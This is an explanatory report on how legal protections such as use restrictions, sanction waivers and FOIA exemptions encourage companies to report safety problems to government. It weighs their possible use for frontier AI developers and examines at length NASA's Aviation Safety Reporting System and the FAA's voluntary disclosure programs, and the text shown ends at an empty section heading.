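# Legal protections that encourage companies to share safety information with government

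## What does a company risk by telling a government about a safety problem?

Legal protections for safety reporting limit what can happen to a company or person after they tell a government about a safety problem. They exist because the people who run a hazardous technology usually learn of its faults before officials do, and reporting those faults can lead to fines, lawsuits, bad press and the loss of secrets. Two American examples have lasted long enough to study. NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and other aviation workers since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) covers companies that share data about hacking threats. Lawyers and AI researchers now ask whether similar protections would get AI developers to tell governments more about their models.

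Suppose a developer is three weeks from releasing a new model when its testers find that the model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The developer can delay the release, add safeguards or sell the model only to a few trusted customers, all without telling anyone. It can also call the government body that tests advanced models. The engineers may want to call, but the company's lawyers will ask who gets to read the notes from the conversation.

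*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) recounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found the hacking potential of its Mythos model hazardous enough to hold back the release. Anthropic also worked with US agencies to look for weak points in government systems, and an official later confirmed that the model had found some in classified ones (Winnipeg Free Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). In June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and Anthropic complied by switching them off for every customer. The company said that the security concern did not warrant the order. The order may have had nothing to do with Anthropic's cooperation with the agencies, but a lawyer at a rival developer would notice that it came after that cooperation.

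### AI institutes and what developers can tell them

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Britain has the UK AI Security Institute. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has no permanent leader.

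These institutes get most of their information from developers who agree to share it. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum, the first such American agreements, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes as a framework for access to major new models before and after their release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements in May 2026, and that CAISI had by then renegotiated the first two. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported more than 40 evaluations up to that point, some of them on unreleased models, and noted that developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can see how the models behave when less restricted.

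An executive order of June 2026 added a framework that lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but participation is again voluntary. The White House finished the framework in August without publishing it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In October the administration announced an industry-wide mandate to notify the government of incidents immediately. A dangerous ability that testers find in an unreleased model is not obviously an "incident", so the developer in the example can probably still choose whether to report it.

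Developers' own promises also leave them that choice. Google DeepMind's safety framework says that if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety, "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities", subject to confidentiality and to considerations around proprietary information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such documents, called the language fairly vague.

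*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) has the fullest list of what a developer could tell an institute. It includes the results of internal and external safety tests; incidents in which a system did harm, and near misses; break-ins and leaks involving model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; safeguards against misuse, including any failures; and plans for current and upcoming training runs, including their computing power and data. Some of this information is much more sensitive than the rest. The paper proposes sending training plans only to government, and sharing test results, incidents and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well.

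### The legal exposures

A company's report to an AI institute, which does not fine companies, can end up with agencies that do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against business practices it considers unfair or deceptive, and in summer 2026 it opened a probe into AI safety on that basis. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that in October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking for documents on security incidents and safeguards and for marketing materials. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives twelve days later.

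The developer in the example should worry most about the request for marketing materials. If it tells an institute in March that its model can break into networks, then tells customers in April that the model is safe, an FTC lawyer can use the two statements to build a deception case. The penalties can go beyond money. The FTC has made companies destroy algorithms they built with unlawfully obtained data.

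Two protections address this exposure. A waiver of sanction is a promise not to impose the penalty, although the agency may still find and record the violation. A use restriction keeps the report out of evidence but lets the agency prove the same facts in other ways. Either one protects a company only from the officials it binds. Several states had already subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety in June, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, and a group of state attorneys general sued the company on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas. An FTC promise would not have stopped the states, because only a federal statute or their own consent could do that.

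A report can also expose a company to private lawsuits that the fault alone might not have led to. People whom an AI system has harmed often cannot prove it, or never find out that an AI system was involved. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, pointed out that disclosures about AI systems help supply the missing information and "can make it easier to bring cases". The report is also a dated record that the company knew about the problem. The company cannot use the hearsay rule to exclude it, because under the federal rules of evidence a party's own statement is not hearsay when the other side offers it.

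A use restriction that binds civil courts would keep the report from the jury. Liability protection goes further by barring lawsuits over a specified act. Kolt and colleagues suggested safe harbors, protections that apply only if the company meets stated conditions, for liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, with environmental and financial regulation as models. Some of those who wrote to NTIA doubted that developers should have a safe harbor where their systems had done harm. Their concern is reasonable, because a rule that protects a company from the consequences of reporting can also leave the injured person without a remedy. The report can sometimes help the defense. NTIA noted that defendants, too, can gain from more information about defensible processes, and a developer that found a hazard, reported it and fixed it has decent evidence that it took care.

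The company also risks publicity. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone, including a journalist, a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer, can request records that a federal agency holds, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. The harm is mostly to reputation, and it falls on the company that reports first. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) called this a classic collective action problem because everyone would learn from shared incidents, but each developer has reason to withhold its own, especially if it cannot trust its competitors to share theirs.

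A FOIA exemption lets an agency withhold a company's report when someone requests it. De-identification, which means removing the details that would reveal who made the report, limits the damage if the contents get out anyway. It works better for pilots, who number many thousands, than for AI developers, only five of which had signed agreements with the American institute by May 2026. Kolt and colleagues also concede that a reader may be able to guess the developer from the tests it ran. They would remove the names from what rivals and outside experts see but keep them in for the government.

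A company also risks losing trade secrets, even if the public never reads its report. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. If a developer gives an agency its training methods without any promise of confidentiality, a future opponent in court could argue that it did not take reasonable steps. If an official leaks the document or a hacker steals it, the information may lose its value whatever a court decides. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, observes that worries about exposing intellectual property can cause under-reporting, and cites the difficulty of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where they did.

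The law can protect companies against leaks by requiring officials to keep the material they receive confidential and penalizing those who don't. Developers can also protect themselves by sending less information. Kolt and colleagues propose incident reports that describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data.

Antitrust law becomes a concern when rivals share information with one another, whether directly or in a group that an institute convenes. A company that reports only to the government has made no agreement with a competitor. Suppose the developer in the example also warns its rivals that models of this size can now break into networks, and they all agree to hold back their releases until somebody finds a fix. That agreement is legally risky, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate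 AI Safety Risks*. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, but they ordinarily skip that weighing and condemn an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which a joint pause closely resembles.

Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most ordinary exchanges of safety information between companies, as long as the companies don't discuss release dates or pricing plans. But he worries about uncertainty. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, an investigation is expensive even for a company that has done nothing wrong, and private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the agencies' views. The relevant protection is an antitrust exemption for the exchange itself. Under CISA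 2015, for example, companies do not violate antitrust law when they give each other information about hacking threats for cybersecurity purposes.

Finally, a company risks losing attorney–client privilege, which keeps its confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice out of court. Privilege never covers the underlying facts, so a plaintiff can question witnesses under oath about the model breaking into a network, whether or not the company reported it. Privilege does cover the lawyers' memo on whether the finding makes the company liable. If the company gives that memo to an agency, it generally loses the privilege against everyone else as well, because most federal appeals courts have refused to let companies waive it for the government alone. A statute can let companies share information with the government without waiving any privilege, as CISA 2015 does for threat information.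 Without such a statute, a careful company sends the test results and keeps the memo, which protects the privilege but gives the institute a less complete account.

### The report, the act of reporting and the conduct

People who argue about "protecting disclosure" often mean different things by it. A law can protect the report by barring anyone from publishing it or using it in court. It can protect the act of reporting by barring lawsuits against the company for having shared the information. Or it can protect the conduct reported by sparing the company some or all of the consequences.

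Suppose a developer released a model with a safeguard it knew was faulty, and a criminal used the model to rob a bank's customers. The developer then told a government institute everything, including some data from the criminal's account with the developer. If the law protects only the report, the bank cannot show it to a jury but can still win by questioning the engineers. If the law protects only the act of reporting, the criminal cannot sue over the disclosed data, but the bank can still sue and use the report as evidence. Only protection for the developer's underlying conduct would shield it from liability for the faulty safeguard, and that kind of protection burdens other people the most.

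| What the company fears | Protection that addresses it | What the protection covers |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator's penalty | Waiver of sanction | The conduct |
| A regulator's use of the report as evidence | Use restriction | The report |
| A lawsuit over harm, with the report as evidence | Use restriction that binds civil courts | The report |
| A lawsuit over the sharing itself | Liability protection for sharing | The act of reporting |
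| Release under FOIA | FOIA exemption, with de-identification as a fallback | The report |
| Loss of trade secrets | Duty of confidentiality on officials | The report |
| An antitrust claim | Antitrust exemption for the exchange | The act of reporting |
| Loss of attorney–client privilege | Non-waiver rule | The report |

Most of these protections do not cover the underlying conduct, so a company can have nearly all of them and still be fully liable for the fault it reported.

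### A simple disclosure calculation

Whether any of this changes a company's decision depends on the expected cost of silence. If p is the chance that the problem comes to light later without the company's help, and D is the cost to the company if it does, the expected cost of silence is p × D. Let E be the expected legal cost of disclosing, and b the value of any benefit the company gets from it, such as expert advice on a fix. (The American institute said in 2024 that it planned to give developers feedback on safety improvements.) A company that cares only about money discloses when the net cost of disclosure, E − b, is less than p × D.

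As an illustration, suppose p is 0.2, D is $100 million, E is $30 million and b is $2 million. Silence costs 0.2 × $100 million, or $20 million, while disclosure costs $30 million − $2 million, or $28 million, so the company stays silent.

Now suppose that a new protection cuts E by $10 million. Disclosure then costs $18 million, so the company reports. With these numbers, a protection that cuts E by less than $8 million would not change the decision. Making discovery more likely could also lead the company to report, even if E stays the same. If p rises to 0.3, silence costs $30 million and the company reports without any new protection. The decision changes once p passes 0.28.

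Several things raise p and D in practice. Employees disclose problems, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats whistleblowers as an important source of information that developers do not volunteer. Late discovery is also damaging. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC's investigation of the two companies came amid scrutiny of security incidents that the public had not known about.

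The calculation leaves out the possibility that a report may start an investigation, and it leaves out people at the company who would report because they think it right. It also assumes that the company already knows about the problem. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A developer that never ran the test has nothing to report and less to explain later.

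Governments can compel companies to report safety problems and also protect them when they do. The EU's regulation on aviation occurrence reporting, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes it, has both mandatory and voluntary schemes, treats reporters non-punitively and requires de-identification. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, draws a related lesson from aviation, that reporting should be separate from liability. It adds that operators, regulators and accident investigators should be separate bodies, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them.

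Generous protection can also encourage companies to delay reporting. If a company may claim the waiver after a journalist has already called, the waiver reduces the penalty for being found out as well as the penalty for reporting, so the company has less to lose by waiting. The FAA sets a deadline for this sort of reason. To qualify for its protection, people must report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

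## How does NASA's aviation reporting system protect people who report?

The ten-day deadline is part of a bargain that grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on December 1, 1974. The plane was heading for Washington in a storm when high crosswinds forced it to divert to Dulles airport in Virginia. It was still 44 miles out when a controller cleared the crew for the approach. The captain took this to mean that he could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only much closer to the airport. The controller thought the crew was responsible for staying clear of the ground. The plane hit a mountainside at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

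Another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier, according to *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents. That airline learned of the near miss through its anonymous reporting program and warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. NASA's *ASRS*, an account of the reporting system that followed, names the other airline as United and adds that its crew discovered the mistake only after landing.

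The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, runs air traffic control and punishes pilots who break its rules, had received warnings before the crash. *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), an article in NASA's safety bulletin CALLBACK, reports that someone had notified the FAA of the United incident. The NTSB found that the Air Force and TWA itself had both told the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase "cleared for the approach", and it listed the agency's slowness to act as a contributing cause of the crash. So the country lacked both a way to pass one airline's warning to the others and an office responsible for acting on such warnings.

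### Why the reports go to NASA

The FAA first tried to collect reports itself, through a voluntary program it opened in spring 1975 and advertised as confidential and non-punitive, but hardly anyone used it. Linda Connell, who directed NASA's system until 2018, says in the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association article *Secret is safe* that the FAA had received no reports after six months.

Pilots had reasons not to trust the FAA with their reports. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a legal history of the program's first years, describes an earlier FAA study of near collisions. People who had supplied data for the study believed that the agency had manipulated it or left it out. In the late 1960s, the FAA had also promised immunity to people who reported near misses, but it withdrew the promise after about a year. According to Connell, the airline pilots' union told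 the FAA that if it wanted a reporting system, another organization would have to receive the reports.

The FAA turned to NASA, which had no power to fine pilots or suspend their certificates. NASA also stood to benefit, because scientists at its Ames Research Center in California needed data for their studies of human error in flight. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and ASRS opened on April 15, 1976. The FAA pays for most of it and grants the legal protection, while NASA sets the policies and runs the operation. The big aviation groups would not recommend the system to their members until the FAA agreed to keep mentions of individual airlines and the make and model of aircraft out of the database.

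When the FAA collected the reports, a pilot had to trust the officials who read an admission to keep it from colleagues who bring enforcement cases. NASA can withhold both the report and the pilot's name from the FAA's enforcement staff. The FAA still has to keep its promise not to ask for them, but pilots no longer have to worry about how an enforcement lawyer might be using a report the agency already holds.

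Sending reports to NASA instead of the FAA also helped with a conflict of interest. The FAA runs air traffic control, so many reports are complaints about the FAA's own work, which it would have an incentive to bury. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) attributed about a third of the reports in the system's first three months to air traffic control staff. Eisenbraun found that some of the system's supporters thought the FAA's inability to withhold or manipulate the findings was at least as important as how quickly and widely the system shared them.

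NASA has tried to stay independent of both the airlines and the FAA. It bars ASRS analysts and managers from holding jobs with the FAA, airlines or similar organizations while they work on the system, though many are retired controllers or pilots. An advisory committee drawn from the aviation community, including the FAA, reviews proposed changes. ASRS issues alerts about hazards but does not recommend how to address them, leaving the FAA and the industry to decide what to do and to argue over the cost.

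The effect of the move to NASA is hard to separate from the effect of stronger immunity for pilots, because both changes came at about the same time. Connell recalls that James Dow, then the FAA's deputy administrator, insisted on making the immunity strong.

### One report, step by step

Suppose a controller assigns a pilot an altitude of 8,000 feet. While the pilot is reprogramming the autopilot, the plane sinks to 7,400 feet. The controller notices, radios the pilot about a possible pilot deviation and gives a telephone number to call. The pilot expects an FAA investigation and fills in NASA's report form that evening, on paper or online.

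The form includes an identification strip. In the 1970s paper version, the strip had spaces for the pilot's name, address and telephone numbers, and for the date and type of event. Pilots used the rest of the form to describe what happened, how they discovered the problem, what contributed to it and how to prevent a repeat. If a controller's log shows that a plane was 600 feet too low, for example, the pilot can explain that the autopilot's display made it easy to enter the wrong number.

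NASA first screens the report for evidence of a crime, evidence of an accident, and hazards urgent enough to need a quick warning. At least two analysts then read it to work out what the danger was. If something is unclear, an analyst uses the identification strip to telephone the pilot. Eisenbraun notes that in 1979 about 16% of reports needed such a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters. The practical reason for asking for names is that analysts could not call people who reported anonymously.

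NASA then stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the pilot without keeping a copy, so a pilot who loses the strip may have trouble proving that the report was filed. Next, NASA removes details that could identify the pilot or anyone else named in the report. It often replaces airport names with "ZZZ". The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an earlier version of the rules, gave 72 hours as the normal time for this step. The current version specifies only that NASA do it in a timely manner. The FAA says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

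If the hazard looks urgent, NASA sends an alert to the FAA or to whoever else can fix it. One of the first alerts, in 1976, concerned an altitude mistake much like the one in the example. A controller near Dallas wanted a pilot to descend to 5,000 feet on reaching an intersection named Abels. The pilot understood "when able, 5,000 feet" and started down at once. Punishing the pilot would not have changed the name, and other crews could have misheard it too. Billings and colleagues recount that after the alert, FAA offices began the paperwork to rename the intersection.

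NASA sent 130 alerts in those first three months and had received 108 answers by mid-August. In 70 of the answers, the FAA or another body reported a fix that was finished, under way or planned. Nineteen of the fixes had already begun when the alert arrived, so the alerts did not prompt all of them.

Some reports also go into a database that anyone can search. The FAA's *Business Rules* puts the share at less than 20%, and AOPA reported that about 7% of reports, chosen by expert reviewers, appear online. NASA warns against treating voluntary reports as a representative sample. Researchers can use them to learn why pilots stray from their altitudes, but not how often they do.

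### What the FAA promises

The pilot in the example has two separate protections, both set out in the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46F, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

The first is a restriction on use. Under federal regulation 14 CFR 91.25, the FAA may not use an ASRS report, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action, except information about accidents and crimes. The FAA also says in the circular that it will not seek the reports and that NASA will not release them or other information that might reveal who was involved. So if the pilot's own report is the only evidence of the lost 600 feet, the FAA cannot take enforcement action over it.

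But the controller saw the plane sink, and the FAA says plainly that it will act on violations it learns about in other ways. Air Facts Journal points out that the FAA usually does have other information when it investigates a pilot who has filed. At that point the pilot needs the second protection, a waiver of sanction. The FAA treats the filing of a report as a sign of "a constructive attitude". It may still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a civil penalty or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

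1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an action under 49 U.S.C. § 44709 that discloses a lack of qualification or competency. (That section lets the FAA re-examine pilots and act against their certificates.)
3. No earlier FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation of federal aviation law or regulations during the five years before the event.
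4. The person proves that they completed a written report and delivered or mailed it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

The pilot in the example probably qualifies because losing 600 feet while distracted is inadvertent, nobody was hurt, and the pilot sent the report the same evening. If the pilot had descended to 7,400 feet on purpose to get under a cloud, the violation would not meet the first condition and the FAA could suspend the certificate, although it would still have to prove the case without the report. The FAA could also suspend the certificate, again without using the report to prove its case, if it had found against the pilot for another violation three years earlier.

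AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, written by a lawyer who advises pilots, confirms that the waiver still applies when the FAA learns of the event first, so it doesn't matter that the controller raised the matter before the pilot filed. This is generous, but the ten-day limit gives a pilot little time to wait and see whether anyone noticed. The words "should have been aware" also prevent a pilot from claiming the waiver months later by saying they didn't know about an obvious mistake.

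The finding of a violation still goes on the pilot's record, as the same lawyer explains, even though the waiver keeps the suspension from taking effect. Under the third condition, that finding also prevents the pilot from using the waiver again for an event in the next five years. Only findings count toward this limit, so a pilot can file reports every week without losing the waiver's protection. AOPA put the share of reports that involve no violation at about 42%.

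The use restriction is a regulation that binds the FAA, while the waiver is an enforcement policy. The circular that explains the waiver includes a notice that its contents do not have the force of law. An FAA administrator tried to abolish the waiver in 1979, and a future one could probably narrow it more easily than change the regulation.

The regulation restrains only the FAA, and the waiver covers only the FAA's fines and suspensions. Neither stops an injured passenger from suing or an employer from firing the pilot, although the passenger or employer would have trouble finding the report because NASA routinely destroys its record of the pilot's name. The waiver applies only to "the person" who filed, so it does not excuse the airline from a penalty for poor training or a badly maintained autopilot. Airlines that want leniency for their own violations have to use other FAA programs. Air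 traffic controllers may also file reports, but a separate agreement protects them from enforcement.

### Crimes and accidents

Neither protection applies when a report describes a crime or an accident. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name still on them. If a person admits on the form to smuggling drugs, prosecutors therefore receive both the admission and the person's name. NASA tells people not to submit such reports to ASRS.

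The exception for accidents can apply to people who have done nothing criminal, because the legal definition includes events that cause death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. Suppose that the pilot in the example, on noticing the mistake, pulls up so sharply that a flight attendant falls and breaks a leg. The error is still inadvertent, but the event is now an accident, so the FAA can use the report as evidence and impose the full penalty. In the program's first three months, NASA passed on 12 accident reports with the names attached, according to Billings and colleagues. One report also went to NASA's lawyers to check whether it described a crime. The lawyers thought it did not, and it went through the normal process.

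There is a good argument for excluding accidents from the protection. The NTSB will investigate them anyway, so the government has less need to promise protection in exchange for the pilot's account, and the people who were hurt have a claim to see someone held responsible. A near miss leaves no wreckage, and if the crew says nothing, others may well never learn of it. The drawback is that protection depends on luck, because the same mistake can lead to an accident or a near miss.

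### How the FAA narrowed the immunity in 1979

The original protection was much broader. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), one timely report waived discipline for everyone involved in the incident, even people who had not filed a report and were not named in one. If a controller reported that a plane had lost 600 feet of altitude, the pilot was protected too. The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether it had a report of the incident. NASA kept a file of dates, times and places, without names, to answer these requests. If the FAA missed the deadline, the waiver applied even if nobody had reported the incident.

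From the beginning, the program excluded accidents and crimes. The FAA could also discipline a pilot for recklessness, gross negligence or willful misconduct, but only on evidence it had gathered independently of the report.

In March 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end what he called "blanket immunity". He wanted to keep the reports confidential but drop the waiver entirely. Bond complained that violators could escape punishment even when other people had witnessed the violation. He told a House subcommittee that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 and had been unable to bring 116 others because of the immunity. He also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

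Bond's figures did not persuade the subcommittee. Its chairman, John Burton, replied that about 28% of the halted cases had failed because the FAA did not or could not ask NASA within 45 days, which a small administrative change could fix. The head of the ASRS advisory committee, John Winant, cited a sample of about 3,300 FAA queries in which only 175 matched a report. In 21 of those, the waiver did not apply because the conduct was deliberate or otherwise excluded, and FAA staff appeared to have dropped the cases by mistake. The immunity stopped some FAA cases, but fewer than Bond supposed. Both sides also argued about whether pilots would keep reporting without the immunity.

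Old distrust of the FAA made the argument worse. The president of the airline pilots' union said that no pilot would give details and "then have the FAA build a case against him". That misread Bond's proposal, under which the FAA would still never have seen the reports. Eisenbraun takes the confusion as a sign of how little credibility the agency had with the people it regulated.

After a hearing in April, Bond agreed to work out new terms with the advisory committee. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1979) took effect on July 1, and most of its terms still apply.

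| | 1976 | 1979 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the waiver covers | Everyone involved in the incident | Only the person who filed | Only the person who filed |
| Who has to establish that a report exists | The FAA, by asking NASA within 45 days | The person who filed | The person who filed |
| Time to file | 5 days, or 5 days to notify NASA and 15 for the full report | 10 days after the violation | 10 days after the violation, or after the person knew or should have known of it |
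| Conduct outside the waiver | Accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence and willful misconduct | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations and lack of competence | The same as in 1979 |
| Effect of an earlier violation | None | No waiver if the FAA had found one since the program began in 1975 | No waiver if the FAA found one in the previous five years |

The compromise also changed what happens to a case once someone has filed. Under the old terms, the FAA closed its investigation when it learned of a report. Since 1979 it has been able to investigate fully and record a violation, stopping only at the penalty. Pilots got something in return, because the FAA wrote the use restriction into its regulations, where it had more legal weight than a promise in a circular. (It was section 91.57 then and is section 91.25 now.)

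The biggest practical change for crews was that one report no longer protects everyone in the cockpit. If the captain and first officer both miss the assigned altitude, each has to file a report with NASA and keep the stamped strip. Eisenbraun expected this to produce more reports about each incident and worried that it would distort a database that was valuable for showing trends.

Under the 1979 rule on earlier violations, a pilot whom the FAA had found in violation even once since 1975 could never use the waiver, and so had less reason to report anything. By 1996 the FAA had replaced that lifetime bar with the five-year limit.

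## How does aviation protect airlines that report their own violations?

The ASRS waiver does not cover airlines, but the FAA has offered them a separate program since 1992, according to AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*. The FAA now calls it the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. An airline that finds a fault in its maintenance or training reports it under its own name, directly to the FAA official who oversees the airline. If the airline also fixes the problem, the FAA waives the civil penalty.

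Nicholas Sabatini, then in charge of safety at the FAA, told Congress in *Critical Lapses in FAA Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) that before such programs existed, airlines warned employees about cooperating with the agency and corrected their mistakes quietly. He argued that a quiet repair fixed the problem at one facility but gave nobody else the chance to look for it.

### From first notice to closing letter

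Suppose an airline's auditor discovers on a Monday morning that mechanics have been skipping a required check of the cargo doors on ten planes. The airline has to notify its principal inspector, the FAA official responsible for that part of its business. Under the current rules, in the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), the agency accepts the report only if it meets five conditions:

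1. The airline notified the FAA immediately, within 24 hours at most, and before the FAA learned of the violation in another way.
2. The violation was neither reckless nor intentional.
3. The violation does not raise a reasonable question about whether the airline is qualified to operate.
4. The airline acted immediately to stop the violation, and the FAA is satisfied with what it did.
5. The airline has developed, or is developing, a "comprehensive fix" and a schedule that satisfy the FAA.

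The fourth condition is probably the most expensive for the airline in the example, because it has to ground the ten planes until somebody checks their doors.

If the inspector and a senior manager both accept the notice, the airline normally has ten business days to send a full written report that explains the root causes and proposes a fix, such as a change to the computer system that schedules the checks. The inspector can send the report back until the proposal is good enough. The airline then carries out the fix under FAA surveillance and does its own audit to see whether the fix worked. If it did, the inspector and the manager close the case. Under the older rules, the airline received a "letter of correction" instead of a civil penalty, but most airlines now get an automated email.

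Reporting late is risky for an airline. The FAA ordinarily rejects disclosures made during an inspection, in anticipation of one, or in connection with an accident, and it can use all of a rejected report as evidence. ASRS reports have stronger protection, since they are generally not used as evidence even when the waiver does not apply.

Like the ASRS waiver, the program is only a policy, but its promise can still help someone in court. AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* (2009) describes a case in which a federal appeals court sided with a man who claimed immunity under the policy.

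### Employee reports and flight data

The airline may learn of the skipped door checks from one of its mechanics. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) lets employees report possible violations to their employer and the FAA together, usually within 24 hours of learning of them. A committee with members from the FAA, the company and usually the employees' union decides by consensus whether to accept each report and what to do about it. It cannot accept reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

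Sabatini explained that if an employee's ASAP report is the FAA's only source of information about a violation, the FAA will not use it for legal enforcement against that employee, and the company will not use it for discipline. If the FAA has other evidence, it may issue a warning notice or a letter of correction, which it deletes after two years. An airline can still make its own voluntary disclosure after the FAA learns of a violation from an ASAP report, so it has no reason to discourage employees from filing first.

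More than 70 operators had joined ASAP by February 2008, but the program was easy to abuse. At Continental Airlines, the committee accepted a report from pilots about an accident in which an engine sucked in and killed a mechanic. The Transportation Department's inspector general, Calvin Scovel, found in *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (2008) that the FAA's guidance did not prohibit accepting such reports, although accident investigators would have looked into the death anyway. A later audit called ASAP, as the FAA ran it, "a missed opportunity", according to AINonline's *FAA industry safety program needs work, DOT says* (2009).

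Airlines also collect data from their planes' computers, in a program called Flight Operational Quality Assurance. Data from thousands of flights can show patterns that a single flight may not, such as crews repeatedly approaching a particular runway too fast. A 2001 regulation prevents the FAA from using data from an approved program for enforcement, except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. In exchange, the airline has to tell the FAA about dangerous trends and what it is doing about them. Twenty airlines took part in early 2008.

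### Keeping the reports from the public

A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 40123, requires the FAA to withhold safety information that companies volunteer if the agency finds that releasing it would discourage them from volunteering more, that the information helps the agency do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety and security responsibilities. The FAA applies the statute through regulations in 14 CFR Part 193.

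The FAA (2006) issued an order extending this protection to the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. Any other agency that wants the reports must first agree in writing to the same limits.

Under exceptions in Part 193, the FAA may release summaries without identifying details to explain why it wants to change a rule. It may also release information to correct a continuing danger, to pursue a criminal case, or to warn of threats to civil aviation. The statute restricts only government agencies, so an injured passenger's lawyer can still ask a court to order the airline to produce its own copy.

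### What Southwest disclosed in 2007

In 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to inspect older 737s for fuselage cracks every 4,500 flights once a plane had made 35,000 flights. If an airline misses an inspection required by this kind of order, called an airworthiness directive, it must ground the plane immediately, and an FAA inspector who learns of the missed inspection must make sure it does.

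Southwest Airlines discovered on March 14, 2007, that it had missed some of these inspections. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Critical Lapses in Federal Aviation Administration Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), the airline's co-founder, Herb Kelleher, said that it had modified its planes so that most of the area no longer needed inspecting, but that its engineers had overlooked a strip about two inches high that still did.

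On March 15, Southwest told Douglas Gawadzinski, the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline, that the mistake might affect 100 planes. Gawadzinski encouraged the airline to make a voluntary disclosure but did not order it to ground the planes. Southwest made the disclosure on March 19, putting the number of planes at 47, which it later reduced to 46. It answered on the form that the violation had stopped, but it kept flying uninspected planes until March 23.

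Scovel's office calculated that the planes made 1,451 flights after the airline first notified the FAA, carrying about 145,000 passengers. Several landed more than once at airports where Southwest could have inspected them. The airline eventually found that five planes had the kind of cracks the directive was meant to catch. Including the months before anyone noticed the mistake, the 46 planes had carried about 6 million people in violation of the directive.

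### What the inspectors reported

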